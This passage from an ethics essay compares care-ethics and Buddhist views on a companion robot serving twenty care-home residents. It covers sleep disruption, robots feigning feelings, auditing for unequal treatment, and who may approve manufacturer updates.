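*Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, a review of the literature, quotes a philosopher's argument that during a pandemic such machines "afford companionship where it is lacking." Joseph has no company but the robot at two in the morning, whereas Claire visits at three on Sunday afternoon, so the robot isn't simply taking her place. The harm is that their late conversation keeps him up and he then sleeps through her visit. The robot could end the conversation at half past one, with his agreement, and he might be awake when Claire arrives.

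A home could also make the robot duller so that nobody grew fond of it, but it might then help residents less. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* reports evidence that older people may benefit more from devices that respond with emotion than from those that don't. It also cites the finding that people readily see human-like intentions in machines. The features that relieve Joseph's loneliness may therefore also persuade him that the robot is his friend.

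In another of Rosero and colleagues' stories, a robot in a shop complains to a colleague that it will be sore tomorrow, though it can't feel anything. The average rating was −39.3, far below the rating for the lie about the dead husband. The setting is very different from Joseph's bedroom, but the result gives a designer some reason not to have the robot tell him that it missed him. If the robot has kept the football scores for him, it can tell him that.

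Buddhists would look at what Joseph is becoming attached to. Part of the robot's appeal is that it wants nothing from him. Those who read Buddhist ethics as consequentialist would weigh his pleasure against Claire's hurt and his loneliness if the robot breaks down. Those who follow Keown's emphasis on virtue would also ask how the robot affects his character. One of the six perfections a bodhisattva practices is *kṣānti*, patient endurance, which includes staying peaceful when other people are difficult. Joseph can practice this with Claire but not with a machine that never annoys him. However, he hasn't taken a bodhisattva's vow, and a care home shouldn't make him practice patience.

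Miao tells companies to create robots with which users can "form meaningful bonds," but also warns about dependence. To protect Joseph, a company would have to measure its success by something other than how long he talks to its robot.

In practice, a care ethicist and a Buddhist would ask for much the same things. The robot should remind Joseph that Claire is coming, keep their conversations from ruining his sleep, and tell Dana if he stops seeing people. Dana should then talk to him, and to Claire if he agrees. The care ethicist and the Buddhist would differ if Joseph and Claire ended up content with a visit every other month. A Buddhist could be satisfied, because neither is suffering. A care ethicist who values the relationship for its own sake might still think they had lost something.

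### Can equanimity keep the robot fair?

The manager has assigned the robot to these twenty people, and it will gather more data on some than on others. Equanimity could limit the resulting favoritism. It requires the robot to respond to similar needs in similar ways, whoever has them. The robot can still remember that Joseph likes football, because equanimity isn't indifference.

A care home can test for unequal treatment by checking the robot's log. Suppose one month's log shows that residents with minor requests waited six minutes on average, but Joseph waited three and Margaret eleven. No one programmed the robot to prefer Joseph. He stays where he is after ringing his bell, while Margaret wanders off, so the robot finds her room empty and closes the call. An engineer could fix this by having the robot look for her.

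The log can't show needs that the robot missed. Dana could find those by looking in on four residents each night, drawn at random without repeats, so that she sees all twenty in five nights. She would write down what each resident needed before checking the robot's record. If the robot had missed one need in ten among talkative residents and four in ten among quiet ones, the home would know that the robot was treating them unequally, even with identical waiting times. The robot might then have to visit the quiet residents more often to serve them equally well.

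A care ethicist worried about parochialism has good reason to welcome such a check, because it leaves each relationship in place and catches only the cases where familiarity with one resident has deprived another of help. But a robot that made everyone wait forty minutes would pass, so the home also needs a standard for how good the care must be. The check also compares residents only with one another, so it can't show whether these twenty people should have a robot while the home across the road has none, which is the first thing Śāntideva would ask.

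### One specification

The table sets out what each side would ask of this robot.

| Requirement | Care ethicist | Buddhist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it attends to | Each resident's needs, how they respond to help, and the strain on staff | Pain, fear and distress in residents and staff alike | Agree |
| Whom it serves | The twenty residents first, because the home has taken responsibility for them | Anyone whose suffering it can relieve; the twenty are a practical assignment | Designer must choose |
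| When it hands over to a person | When someone refuses help, asks about a death, or shows distress it can't interpret or relieve | The same, because it lacks the wisdom to overrule anyone | Agree |
| How success is measured | Whether care met the need, in the resident's view where possible, and whether relationships last | Whether people suffer less over time, including from attachment to the robot | Designer must choose |
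| Who may change it | Residents, families and staff, with a named manager who answers for the result | On Miao's view, older people and carers in dialogue; on the model of the burning house, whoever is wisest | Designer must choose |

A robot that watches for distress all night has to record a good deal, so the agreement about attention depends on residents knowing what it records and who can see it. Rosero and colleagues' least popular story, which scored −74.6, was about a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a guest.

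Both traditions could accept giving the twenty residents priority except in an emergency. Agreeing on what counts as success is harder, because the two measures can conflict. If Joseph is cheerful but Claire has stopped visiting, a distress score will have improved while a count of visits has fallen. Averaging the two will hide the problem, so it would be better to report both and have Dana find out why they diverge.

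The last row matters most when the manufacturer sends an update. Suppose a new version makes the robot chattier, and Joseph is again awake until three. In the parable, the father consults nobody, although Reeves stresses that he succeeds by appealing to what his children already want. Miao is closer to the care ethicists and wants older people to take an equal part in design. Miao also includes the robots in this dialogue but doesn't explain what they would contribute. The home could let the manufacturer install urgent safety repairs at once, but have it test any changes to the robot's speech or touch with a few willing residents first. If Joseph or Luis objects, the manager should be able to restore the old version the same day.
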